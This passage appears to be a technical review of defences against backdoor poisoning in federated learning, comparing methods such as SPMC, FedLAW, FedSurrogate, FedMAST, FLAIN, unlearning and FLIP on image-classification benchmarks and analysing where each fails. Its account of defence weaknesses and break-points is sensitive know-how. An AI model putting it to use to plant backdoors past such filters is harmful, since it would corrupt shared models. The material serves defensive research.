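The server can weight each client's update instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. *SPMC* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares each client with the combined model of all the other clients and gives less weight to those that deviate. Clients also correct their own training by projecting gradients that point away from the others' combined model back towards that model's direction. He and colleagues report strong protection with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

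Abacha and colleagues found that the accuracy survived but so did the backdoor. These are averages over three attacks, in per cent:

| Dataset | FedAvg accuracy | SPMC accuracy | FedAvg attack success | SPMC attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 76.6 | 72.6 |

SPMC hardly changed either number and identified only 1% of the malicious updates, perhaps partly because of how it measures similarity. According to He and colleagues' slides on the method, the server compares whole models, which all start the round from the same parameters. If the shared parameter vector has length 100 and two clients each move it by 1 at right angles to it and to each other, their models still have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Unless the server rescales such scores, all clients get nearly the same weight.

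The comparison may also be unfair to SPMC. Abacha and colleagues describe its reweighting but not its correction of the clients' gradients, so they may have tested only the server-side part. Attackers who control their own training could skip the correction anyway.

Even if the server reduces only the attacker's weight, it may not reduce it enough to remove the backdoor. In the earlier calculation with nine honest clients at 0 and an attacker at 10, the parameter moves towards 1 under FedAvg. If the server lowers the attacker's weight from 1 to 0.3, the parameter settles at 0.32 and stays there for as long as the attack continues. Whether 0.32 is enough for the backdoor to work depends on the model.

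### Learning the weights during training

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the weights as something to optimise along with the model. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model x and weights w that minimise

w₁L₁(x) + w₂L₂(x) + … + wₙLₙ(x)

where Lᵢ is client i's loss. The weights add up to 1, none can exceed a cap t, and at most s of them can be above zero. If the server expects f attackers and sets s = n − f and t = 1/(n − f), it has to exclude exactly f clients and weight the rest equally. A higher cap lets it weight honest clients unequally.

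Each training step takes two exchanges with the clients:

1. The server sends out the model, and the clients return their gradients.
2. The server uses the current weights to take a trial step, and sends out the trial model.
3. The clients return their losses and gradients at the trial model.
4. The server raises the weight of clients whose first gradient agrees with the weighted gradient at the trial model, and lowers the weight of clients with a high loss.
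5. It keeps the s largest weights, adjusts them to meet the cap and the total, and takes the real step from the original model.

Parsa and colleagues want unequal weights because removing attackers can leave some classes scarce among the remaining clients. But the formula favours clients with a low loss, which can mean less weight for those with scarce data. In the toy model with a cap of 1/8, the server brings the sum to its minimum of zero by setting the model to 0, giving each of the eight similar clients a weight of 1/8 and ignoring the two unusual ones. Dropping clients would lower the sum less if the network were large enough to fit everyone's data, since every client's loss could then become small.

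Parsa and colleagues proved that training with FedLAW converges to a neighbourhood of a solution, and that the size of this neighbourhood depends on the bias and noise remaining in the aggregated update. In tests with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a label-flipping attack, compared with 62.2% for the next best defence. With more uneven data and attackers who reversed their gradients, the figures were 59.4% and 56.2%. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds. FedLAW was also more accurate than its rivals after the same number of exchanges, so the second exchange need not double the total communication.

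The FedLAW experiments include a backdoor among their five attacks, but the main results are accuracies, which are weak evidence of whether the backdoor survived. FedLAW weights clients by their reported loss and by how well their gradients agree with those of other clients. A backdoor client that does well on ordinary examples can truthfully report a low loss, and its gradient may largely agree with the others.

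### FedSurrogate: finding the layers and the suspects

Abacha and colleagues' FedSurrogate defence combines several of these ideas. It readmits some rejected clients at a lower weight and repairs the updates of the rest instead of discarding them.

The first stage looks for the layers where clients disagree most. For each layer ℓ, the server computes

d(ℓ) = average over all pairs of clients i, j of [1 − cos(Δᵢ(ℓ), Δⱼ(ℓ))]

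where Δᵢ(ℓ) is the part of client i's update that belongs to that layer. It divides each d(ℓ) by the median over layers and picks the five highest, which it calls critical. The server then clusters the clients using only those layers. The largest cluster, which has to contain more than half of the clients, becomes the trusted group, and everyone else is a suspect.

The idea is that a backdoor is concentrated in a few layers, so including the others dilutes the evidence. But honest clients' updates can also differ, and most pairs contain two honest clients. With 16 honest clients and four attackers, 120 of the 190 pairs are of this kind, and only 64 pair an honest client with an attacker. Suppose that in one layer the honest pairs are 0.2 apart, the mixed pairs are 1 apart and the attackers are identical. That layer's d is 0.46, so a clean layer where every pair is 0.6 apart would rank above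 it. Choosing five layers leaves some room for such mistakes.

The second stage corrects the grouping in both directions. It uses a fixed set of layers from the middle and end of the network, so that scores are comparable between rounds. In those layers, let wⱼ be client j's parameters, w* the average over all clients and g* the average update. The client's score is

sⱼ = cos(wⱼ − w*, g*)

The server rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and averages them over the rounds in which the client has taken part. It then makes two changes:

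- It moves a trusted client to the suspects if the client's score is above q₃ + 1.5(q₃ − q₁), where q₁ and q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the trusted group's scores.
- It rescues a suspect whose score is at or below ε = min(ζ, median score of the suspects), with ζ = 0.4.

Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients have high scores, but both rules treat a high score as a sign of attack, as FedGrad does with a similar score. The rules make sense if attackers train more than honest clients. Before rescaling, a client scores 1 if it moves further than average in the average direction and −1 if it moves less far. The attackers in these experiments made more passes over their data than honest clients, so the score may partly reflect the extra training. An attacker who made no extra passes might be harder to catch, and an honest client with a lot of data might look suspicious.

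Because ε can't exceed the suspects' median, the server can rescue only about half of them. This suits rounds where about half the suspects are attackers. If nobody attacks and the clustering flags six honest clients, the server will normally rescue no more than three. Abacha and colleagues tested FedAvg without an attack but don't report an attack-free test of FedSurrogate, so how much it harms the global model when nobody attacks is unknown.

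They varied ζ on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 cut false rejections from 24.7% to 3.7%, with most of the drop between 0.3 (about 15%) and 0.4. Detection was 99.8% at both 0.1 and 0.4 but fell at 0.5. They chose 0.4 from this sweep and also used CIFAR-10 for their main results, so the setting may suit that dataset particularly well.

### Replacing the suspect layers

The third stage deals with the suspects that the server didn't rescue. For each one, it finds the most similar trusted client, judged by the critical layers, and copies that client's critical layers over the suspect's. The suspect's other layers stay as they were. The new global model is then

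x = (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

where xᵢ is client i's model after any replacement. The weight λ is 1 for a trusted client, 0.7 for a rescued one and 0.3 for one with replaced layers.

In the critical layers, the copy adds no information, because the average is the same as if the server had discarded the suspect's layers and raised the donor's weight from 1 to 1.3. Abacha and colleagues say that replacement avoids the loss of effective sample size that comes with excluding clients, but in these layers it slightly increases the noise. With 16 trusted clients, four replaced ones, and independent noise of equal size, the variance of the average is 1.5% higher than if the server had dropped the four, provided each copies a different donor. If all four copy the same donor, it is 7% higher.

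In the other layers, the suspect's own parameters do count, at a weight of 0.3. This lowers the variance by about 11% on the same assumptions and keeps some of what the suspect learned from clean data. So the third stage is useful because it keeps the layers it doesn't replace. A simpler design might leave out the suspect layers and give the remaining ones the same weight of 0.3. *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also works at the level of layers, aggregating only part of each model.

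Copying could strengthen an attack if an attacker gets into the trusted group. Attackers with the same goal are likely to resemble one another, so the missed attacker may become the donor for the rest. If the server trusts one attacker along with 16 honest clients and catches three other attackers, the trusted attacker would have 10.6% of the total weight in the critical layers, compared with 5.9% if the server had dropped the other three.

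The ablations don't show whether replacement is worthwhile. Abacha and colleagues report that every component raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and that rescuing suspects gave the largest gain, 1.56 points, so replacement must have given less. When they chose donors by straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 85.9% and attack success barely changed.

That 2.06-point fall is larger than the whole benefit of replacement, which would mean that a badly chosen donor is worse than none. It is also surprisingly large, since the change only moves a weight of 0.3 from one trusted client to another, four times per round. Differences between runs might explain some of it. The FedSurrogate paper compares replacement with SPMC's reweighting, but SPMC failed to find the attackers. A better test would keep FedSurrogate's first two stages and compare replacement against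 discarding the suspects and against raising the donors' weights.

### How well FedSurrogate works

These are averages over three attacks: a fixed trigger, a trigger split among the attackers, and Neurotoxin. The setup has 20 clients, four attackers and uneven data. The last two columns give the range over the three attacks. All figures are percentages, except the change in accuracy, which is in percentage points.

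| Dataset | Accuracy | Change from FedAvg | Attack success | Detection | False rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.10 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 99.5–100 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.78 | −1.27 | 0.16 | 99.8–100 | 1.1–1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.65 | −2.40 | 1.77 | 99.0–99.8 | 5.2–9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.68 | −3.07 | 0.24 | 98.8–99.8 | 2.3–7.9 |

The CIFAR-100 result is good, though it slightly exceeds the 3-point limit that Abacha and colleagues claim for every setting. On CIFAR-10, FLAME allowed almost the same attack success (1.79%), but its accuracy was 4.35 points lower, probably in part because of its clipping and noise.

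FedSurrogate's advantage over other filters shrinks when clients have similar data, because there are fewer honest outliers to rescue. With an even split of CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate reached 91.2% accuracy and AlignIns 91.0%, and both kept attack success below 0.4%.

With 100 clients instead of 20, accuracy under attack fell from 87.9% to 77.4%. FedAvg without an attack fell almost as much, from 89.2% to 80.0%, so most of the loss comes from splitting the data among more clients. The gap between the two ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 points, with no upward trend.

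Abacha and colleagues also tested attacks that take layers into account. The hardest to handle was an existing attack that finds the layers a backdoor needs and poisons only those. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded only 1.1% of the time, but false rejections of honest clients rose to 16.4% and accuracy fell to 84.7%. Two attacks they designed against FedSurrogate succeeded less than 2.6% of the time, and accuracy stayed near 87.5%.

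The defence becomes much less effective when more than seven of the 20 clients are attackers. Attack success was below 1.6% with up to seven attackers, then rose to 15% with eight and 75% with nine, while accuracy stayed at 84–85%. The rise is sharp because the clustering rule requires at least 11 members in the trusted cluster, and with nine attackers there are only 11 honest clients. If even one of them looks unusual, a cluster of the required size has to include an attacker.

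### FedMAST's acceptance floor and doubtful rounds

A server may also want to limit how many clients it can reject in one round. Subramanian and colleagues built such a limit into FedMAST, along with a more cautious way to combine the updates when the evidence is unclear. With ten clients per round, the main steps are:

1. The server runs three tests on each update. They compare it with the round's other updates, check whether related features fit together, and compare it with records of earlier rounds. It flags any client that fails at least two.
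2. It separately flags clients whose updates have drifted in a consistent direction over several appearances.
3. It accepts everyone else. If fewer than five clients remain, it readmits the least suspicious flagged clients until it has five.
4. It never readmits a client in this way because of a shortage if the drift test flagged it, or if it failed all three other tests and exceeded one limit by a factor of two.
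5. If the round looks reliable, the server averages the accepted updates. If the round looks doubtful, it takes their coordinate-wise median. With fewer than three accepted updates, it leaves the model unchanged.

A round counts as doubtful if the server had to readmit any client, if the drift test flagged any client, or if the updates split into two distinct clusters. When they split, the server starts from the cluster closer to its records of past behaviour. If the accepted updates are much further from those records than the rejected ones, the server may have accepted the wrong group, so it selects again. The server doesn't add doubtful rounds to its records, so an attacker can't use those rounds to shift what counts as normal behaviour.

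The readmission rule and the median partly work against each other. Readmitting a client makes the round doubtful, so the server always takes the median in that round instead of averaging the updates. Suppose it accepts three ordinary clients that send −1 and readmits two unusual ones that send +4. The average is +1, but the median is −1, the same as it would be without the two readmitted clients.

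Subramanian and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and a seventh, CovertLayers, which they designed to evade FedMAST. BC-Layers poisons only the layers that a backdoor needs, LGA imitates honest updates layer by layer, and DBA splits the trigger among the attackers. Accuracy and attack success are for the last 100 of 200 rounds, and all figures are percentages.

| Attack | Malicious accepted | Honest rejected | Rounds using the median | Accuracy | Attack success |
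| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrain-and-scale | 3.5 | 16.3 | 81.0 | 94.6 | 2.6 |
| Neurotoxin | 0 | 10.4 | 77.5 | 94.5 | 1.1 |
| BC-Layers | 0 | 15.4 | 56.5 | 94.5 | 1.0 |
| LGA | 7.7 | 23.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 1.6 |
| DBA | 0 | 4.2 | 100 | 94.4 | 0.9 |
| 3DFed | 0 | 9.8 | 56.1 | 94.0 | 1.2 |
| CovertLayers | 0 | 14.7 | 67.8 | 94.8 | 1.0 |

The protection is strong, and other defences did far worse. For example, FLAME kept 95.1% accuracy under the LGA attack, but the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. The CovertLayers attack succeeded 26% of the time against FLAME and almost always against Multi-Krum and AlignIns.

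The median was meant for doubtful rounds, but most rounds in these experiments were doubtful. The drift test alone could account for many of them. If 15% of clients exceed both its percentile limit and its fixed minimum, a random group of ten contains at least one such client 80% of the time, with or without an attack.

Using the median so often could slow training badly, since in BackFed it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points when models were trained from scratch. The six main experiments can't show whether it did, because their models were already well trained at the start. In the CovertLayers run, accuracy averaged 92.3% over all 200 rounds, which implies about 89.8% for the first 100. That model was still improving, but it is unclear whether FedMAST slowed its training, because there was no matching FedAvg run without attacks.

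It is also unclear how much protection the median adds, because Subramanian and colleagues removed several of the tests one at a time but used the median for doubtful rounds in every experiment. The median may matter most under LGA, where attack success stayed below 2% even though the filter classified every client correctly in only 9% of the attacked rounds. When they raised the number of LGA attackers to five of the ten clients in each round, attack success averaged 8% and reached 14% in the final round, while accuracy stayed around 96%.

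In all the main runs, FedMAST also started with records from 50 rounds of training without an attack, which gave it examples of normal updates that a new system wouldn't have. Subramanian and colleagues ran one test without those records, with a constrain-and-scale attacker active from the first round. The server accepted the malicious updates during its two warm-up rounds, and attack success was about 20% in each. From the third round on, it rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates.

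LGA might be harder to defend against from a cold start. Each of the three ordinary tests caught less than 2% of LGA's malicious updates, while the drift test caught 89%. But the drift test can't flag a client until its fifth appearance, which takes about 50 rounds if the server picks that client once every ten rounds.

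## Repairing the global model after aggregation

A server that can repair the global model after aggregation doesn't need to filter updates as strictly. It can average every update, including any that carry a backdoor, and try to erase the backdoor later. Some repairs need only the global model, so they also work with secure aggregation. But the parameters that hold the backdoor are unknown, and a repair can also erase what the model learned from honest clients.

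### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to train the global model further on data that the server trusts. Fenaux and colleagues write this as

w′ = (1 − γ)·w + γ·T(w, f)

Here w is the global model after aggregation, f is a small clean dataset, and T(w, f) is w after training on f. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the server moves w towards T(w, f).

Fine-tuning can erase what the global model learned from clients whose data are not represented in the server's clean dataset. In the toy model with eight clients at 0 and two unusual ones at 10, the correct shared value is 2. If the clean data resemble only the eight similar clients, fine-tuning pulls the model towards 0. The repaired model is at 1 with γ = 0.5 and at 0 with γ = 1, which is the same result as filtering out the two unusual clients. If the clean data have the same mix as the clients' data, the model stays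 at 2.

A single repair at the end of training can't slow training, but the backdoor works until then. Repairing after every round removes the backdoor sooner, but causes a permanent bias when the clean data are unrepresentative. For example, if the server moves the toy model a tenth of the way to 0 after each round of FedAvg, the model settles at about 1.6, no matter how many rounds follow.

Gentle fine-tuning is often too weak to remove a backdoor. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues trained models with ten clients, one of them malicious, and then let the nine honest clients continue training without the attacker. The attack's success rate fell only from 96.2% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, and from 98.9% to 77.2% on MNIST.

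Fenaux and colleagues therefore adapted a harsher method, super-fine-tuning, which starts with a high learning rate. On federated models this often made the gradients explode and destroyed the model, so they limited the length of each gradient and called the new method clipped super-fine-tuning. After 100 passes over 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, it had removed an ordinary patch backdoor that one client in 20 had planted. They seem to have applied it once, to the trained model.

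### Pruning quiet neurons

Some neurons in a backdoored network respond to the trigger but stay quiet on clean inputs. Pruning switches them off. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, designed a version in which the clients help to choose the neurons. After training ends:

1. Each client measures the average activity of each neuron on its own data, and sends the server a ranking or a list of votes.
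2. The server combines these and prunes the quietest neurons first, until accuracy falls too far.
3. The clients may fine-tune the pruned model, usually for about ten rounds.
4. The server sets unusually large positive or negative weights in the last convolutional layer to zero.

The server needs a small validation set to decide when to stop. Without one, it has to rely on accuracies that the clients report, which attackers can falsify.

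Pruning alone was unreliable. Pruning with voting reduced attack success to below 10% for only seven of 18 backdoors on MNIST. In some of the other cases, the backdoor used neurons that the model also needed for its normal behaviour, so the server couldn't prune them without losing accuracy.

Fine-tuning after pruning can also revive the backdoor, because the attackers take part in it. On CIFAR-10, steps 1, 2 and 4 cut attack success from 87.6% to 13.0% and accuracy from 72.4% to 71.1%. Adding fine-tuning (step 3) recovered 0.4 points of accuracy but raised attack success to 32.7%. The trade-off was better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where fine-tuning recovered 3.9 points of accuracy and added 4.5 points of attack success.

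### Reversing what quiet neurons learned

Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FLAIN*, proposed reversing the training of quiet neurons instead of switching them off. The server acts once, after training:

1. It runs some clean images through the model and records the average activity of each neuron that feeds into one fully connected layer.
2. For every neuron below a threshold, it reverses the change that training made to the outgoing weights. A weight that started at w₀ and moved by Δw becomes w₀ − Δw.
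3. It measures accuracy on the clean images, raises the threshold and repeats, until accuracy has fallen by a set tolerance of at most 3.5 percentage points.
4. It rescales the layer's weights to their original overall length.

Suppose a weight leading to the attacker's target class starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.5. If the trigger raises the neuron's activity to 5, the neuron adds 2.5 to the target's score. After pruning, it adds nothing. After reversal, the weight is −0.3, so the neuron subtracts 1.5, which can help cancel parts of the backdoor in neurons that the server hasn't found.

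Reversing a neuron's weights could do more harm than pruning it if the neuron detects a rare but genuine feature, because reversal makes that feature count against the correct class. A neuron with an activity of 5 on one image in 1,000 and zero on the rest has an average activity of only 0.005. Ding and colleagues used 60 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the simpler datasets, so the accuracy check might include no images with that feature.

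The comparison between FLAIN and pruning the same layer used CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of ten. The results are percentages averaged over three backdoors. The uneven data split has α = 0.5.

| Repair | Accuracy, even | Attack success, even | Accuracy, uneven | Attack success, uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (FedAvg) | 85.1 | 97.3 | 79.1 | 94.5 |
| Pruning | 83.0 | 54.6 | 73.6 | 86.7 |
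| FLAIN | 83.7 | 0.1 | 76.0 | 1.8 |

FLAIN was better than pruning on both measures. It lost 1.4 points of accuracy when data was spread evenly across clients and 3.0 when it was spread unevenly. The attackers also split the trigger among themselves in the uneven runs, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Attack success stayed near zero even when 10 of the 20 clients were malicious, which is an advantage over filters that usually need an honest majority.

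All the updates went into the average, so the results are also good evidence that a server can admit every update and repair the model later. But FLAIN reverses weights until accuracy falls by the tolerance, and the published algorithm returns the first model past that point, so a model with no backdoor would lose accuracy too. Ding and colleagues report no test without an attack, which would show how large that loss is.

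### Subtracting a client's past updates

If the server has identified an attacker, it can try to remove everything that client contributed. Researchers call this unlearning. Wu, Zhu and colleagues subtract the attacker's share of every past average:

M′ = M − (1/N) × (sum of the attacker's past updates)

where M is the final global model and N is the number of clients. The server needs only a running total for each client, not every update separately, but it does need individual updates, so ordinary secure aggregation rules this out.

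Subtracting the attacker's past updates is not enough to repair the model, because the honest clients' updates were partly reactions to them. Suppose nine honest clients pull one parameter towards 0, an attacker pulls it towards 10, and each update covers half the distance. FedAvg settles at 1, where the attacker adds 0.45 to the average in every round and the honest clients together subtract 0.45. After ten rounds there, the attacker's contributions total 4.5, and subtracting them moves the parameter from 1 to −3.5. After 100 rounds, subtracting them moves it to −44. The result overshoots the correct value of 0 because the honest clients' corrections are still in the model.

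Wu, Zhu and colleagues repair this damage with distillation. The server runs unlabelled images through the old, backdoored model and trains the damaged model to reproduce its predictions. If none of the images contains the trigger, the old model has little chance to pass on the backdoor. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
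| After the attack | 84.1 | 96.2 |
| After subtraction | 32.9 | 0.0 |
| After distillation | 84.8 | 2.2 |
| Retrained without the attacker | 84.3 | 3.8 |

Distillation recovered all the lost accuracy in these tests, and it does not require the clients to take part. The server had as many unlabelled images as one client, and every client's data had the same distribution. If a server wrongly removes an honest client with unusual data, distillation can restore only what the old model's outputs on the server's images reflect.

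Unlearning can also fail if the server misses some attackers. When four attackers each planted a piece of a trigger on MNIST, the complete trigger still worked after the server unlearned one of them. The server had to unlearn at least two to disable it.

Later methods try to limit the damage or need less information. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for classifying road conditions, subtracts an attacker's contributions in the same round that the server excludes that attacker. The missing corrections are smaller at that point than at the end of training, which agrees with the calculation above. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), the server uses stored updates and a small clean dataset to construct the changes it subtracts. It does this for a few rounds, then fine-tunes the model with the remaining clients.

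*FedUP* (2025) prunes weights to unlearn malicious clients and then runs recovery rounds. Test accuracy stayed about the same, but the method had to prune more weights when clients had similar data, perhaps because malicious and honest training then share more of the network. Uneven data make filtering harder but may make this kind of repair easier.

In a test with uneven data, *FedCARE* (2026) reduced the attack success rate to zero with 79.4% accuracy, while two other unlearning methods left the attack success rate above 25%. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) doesn't require a known trigger or a large clean dataset. During training, it builds a generator of suspicious patterns, which the server then uses to clean the finished model.

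### Training against reconstructed triggers

Honest clients can also do the repair themselves. In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), each honest client looks for possible triggers in the global model it receives. It searches for a small patch that makes the model assign its images to some other class, by minimising

(loss for the other class) + α × (size of the patch)

where α is a weighting factor and not the Dirichlet parameter. The client adds the patch to its images, keeps their correct labels, and trains on both these and the ordinary images. This is the opposite of what the attacker does. It happens in every round, needs no data at the server, and takes extra computation on the clients. When the finished model is in use, the system also refuses to answer if the model's confidence is below a threshold.

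Zhang and colleagues analysed how this training changes the loss for a model with a single layer, one honest client and one attacker. Let zₖ be the amount by which the defence changes the model's score for class k on some input. If L and L′ are the losses for label y without and with the defence, then

min(z) − z_y ≤ L′ − L ≤ max(z) − z_y

where the minimum and maximum run over all classes. For an input with the trigger, y is the attacker's target and the defender wants the loss to rise. For a clean input, y is the correct label and the defender wants the loss to stay about the same.

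The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to label y, so a lower loss on the target label means the attack is more likely to succeed. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. With a confidence threshold of 0.4, the system refuses to answer once the loss exceeds 0.92, provided that no other class has a higher probability. To cause a refusal, the defence has to raise the loss by 0.81. With this threshold, the system also rejects clean inputs when the model is unsure, which lowers main-task accuracy.

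Under the theorem, if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one, the lower limit for triggered inputs is at least zero. But this limit depends on a minimum over all classes, including the target class, so with a single target it cannot exceed zero. At best, this guarantees that the defence doesn't make the backdoor stronger. The upper limit for clean inputs is never below zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small, so the case for FLIP depends on experiments.

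A shorter version of *FLIP*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, tests the defence's two parts separately. Four of the ten clients in each round were malicious, and the attack began after the model had converged. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.7 / 100 | 80.4 / 100 | 77.8 / 84.7 |
| Confidence threshold only | 96.9 / 51.8 | 79.7 / 98.5 | 72.9 / 83.1 |
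| Training against triggers only | 97.2 / 22.4 | 78.8 / 30.7 | 75.3 / 52.5 |
| Both | 96.6 / 1.9 | 73.0 / 17.7 | 71.3 / 22.9 |

On CIFAR-10, FLIP lost 6.5 points of accuracy. About four of these came from adding the threshold, which makes the model decline to answer some clean inputs but doesn't reduce what it has learned. An operator could recover these points by lowering the threshold, but more attacks would then succeed. On MNIST, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut attack success only from 1.9% to 0.9%, while accuracy fell from 96.6% to 88.9%. Since every run began with a converged model, the results don't show how much FLIP would slow early training.

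A server can instead use reconstructed triggers to filter updates. In *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) compare the old and new global models to generate likely triggers, then discard any client model that responds to them. They warn that imprecise triggers could make the server exclude honest clients and slow convergence. An imprecise trigger should do less harm in FLIP, where it only adds some odd images with correct labels to a client's training data.

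The trimmed mean outperformed FLIP on CIFAR-10 when attackers took part in only one round and tried to replace the global model. It kept 80.0% accuracy with 5.8% attack success, compared with 73.4% and 7.8% for FLIP. When the attack continued over multiple rounds, however, the backdoor succeeded 91.8% of the time with the trimmed mean.

### The Hammer and Anvil framework

Fenaux and colleagues offer an explanation for results like these. They describe an attack by its deviation, δ, which is the distance between the average honest result and the average malicious result in one round:

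δ = ‖ E[average of T(w, dᵢ) over honest clients] − E[average of T(w, dᵢ ∪ bᵢ) over malicious clients] ‖

Here dᵢ is a client's ordinary data, bᵢ is a malicious client's set of triggered examples, and E is the expected value. T is the training function from the fine-tuning formula.

Filtering and robust aggregation (the "anvil") work best when δ is large, because malicious updates then stand out or exceed the rule's limits. Repair (the "hammer") works best when δ is small, because a little clean training can then undo the backdoor without overwriting the rest of the model.

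Suppose a filter stops every attack with δ above 4 and a repair erases every backdoor with δ below 3. Together they leave a gap only between 3 and 4, so an attack at 3.5 may get past both. The server could close the gap with a stricter filter, which would discard more honest updates, or with stronger fine-tuning, which would erase more of what the model learned from honest clients. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences overlap and leave no gap.

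δ measures only how far an update is from the honest average, so it can be the same for two updates that point in different directions, even when only one of them supports a backdoor. It also covers only one round, while a repair at the end has to undo the accumulated effect of many. The argument also fits clipping poorly, because clipping still lets part of a distant update into the average.

### Testing the combined defences

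To test the framework, Fenaux and colleagues assumed an adversary that knows the honest updates, the defence and its settings. On CIFAR-10, it defeated every defence they tested individually, with one to four malicious clients out of 20. They then added clipped super-fine-tuning to six filters and aggregation rules.

The table shows results for the three successful combinations when eight of the 20 clients are malicious. Multi-Metrics scores client models on three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. The bottom row shows FedAvg without and with the repair. All figures are percentages.

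| Filter | Accuracy, no repair | Attack success, no repair | Accuracy, repaired | Attack success, repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | 80.06 | 98.25 | 74.86 | 13.66 |
| Krum | 79.90 | 99.98 | 76.03 | 26.87 |
| Multi-Metrics | 78.61 | 99.30 | 79.56 | 35.51 |
| None | 84.64 | 99.99 | 82.15 | 98.70 |

Neither filtering nor repair was much use alone, but together they greatly reduced attack success. This strongly supports combining them, especially against a well-informed adversary.

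The other three combinations failed. Norm clipping with repair failed against four attackers, with attack success of 67.9%. Two versions of a rule that takes the median of group averages each failed against two attackers, with attack success of 84.7% and 94.3%, and both had also failed against two without repair. All three limit the influence of distant updates without discarding them, whereas the successful combinations discard whole updates. This difference seems to matter, although the framework puts both kinds of defence in one category.

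Fenaux and colleagues write that their approach works "with minimal degradation to benign accuracy". The three successful combinations lost 9.8, 8.6 and 5.1 points from the undefended model's 84.64% accuracy, which is hard to call minimal. The defence with the lowest attack success also lost the most accuracy.

Only part of this loss comes from the repair. FLAME had already lost 4.6 points before fine-tuning, which removed another 5.2. For Multi-Metrics, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about a point, presumably because of the extra training. The undefended model also learned from the eight attackers' ordinary data, so a FedAvg model trained on the 12 honest clients alone would be a fairer baseline.

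The claim of success also depends on counting an attack as defeated if it works less than 50% of the time. Multi-Metrics fails if the limit is 30%, only FLAME passes at 20%, and no defence passes at 10%.

The remaining attack success probably reflects more than ordinary error. Against four simpler attacks, also with eight malicious clients, the same three defences left attack success between 3% and 4%, except for Krum against model replacement, where it was 22%. The attack success rate on a clean model is therefore unlikely to be much above 4%. On MNIST, the fully informed adversary still succeeded between 12% and 37% of the time against models with nearly 98% accuracy, so much of the backdoor seems to have survived in some of these runs.

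Since a real server can't measure attack success, Fenaux and colleagues recommend keeping the most accurate version of the model produced during fine-tuning. In all 12 cases they checked, attack success for this version was below their limit of 50%. However, another version might have had a much weaker backdoor and only slightly lower accuracy.

The experiments also don't show whether repair lets a server admit more honest updates, because the filters were as strict as before and Krum still used one update per round. Using the same repair with progressively looser filters would test this.

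The combined defences need clean data equal to 4% of the training set, and adding more helped little. For CIFAR-10 this means 2,000 labelled images, slightly fewer than one client holds. Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting the data from public sources, volunteers or a trusted client. That may be practical for photographs of everyday objects but is harder for medical scans or private messages, which are often the reason for using federated learning.

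The clean data must also represent all the clients. When Fenaux and colleagues split CIFAR-10 unevenly (α = 0.5), the three defences reached between 70.1% and 74.3% accuracy, and attack success ranged from 12.6% to 37.9%. They don't report accuracy without a defence for that split, so it is unclear how much accuracy the defences lost. Their method assumes that the server's images come from the same overall distribution as the clients' data. Data from a trusted client with an unusual mix of classes wouldn't meet that assumption, and fine-tuning on it could erase what the model had learned from the other clients.
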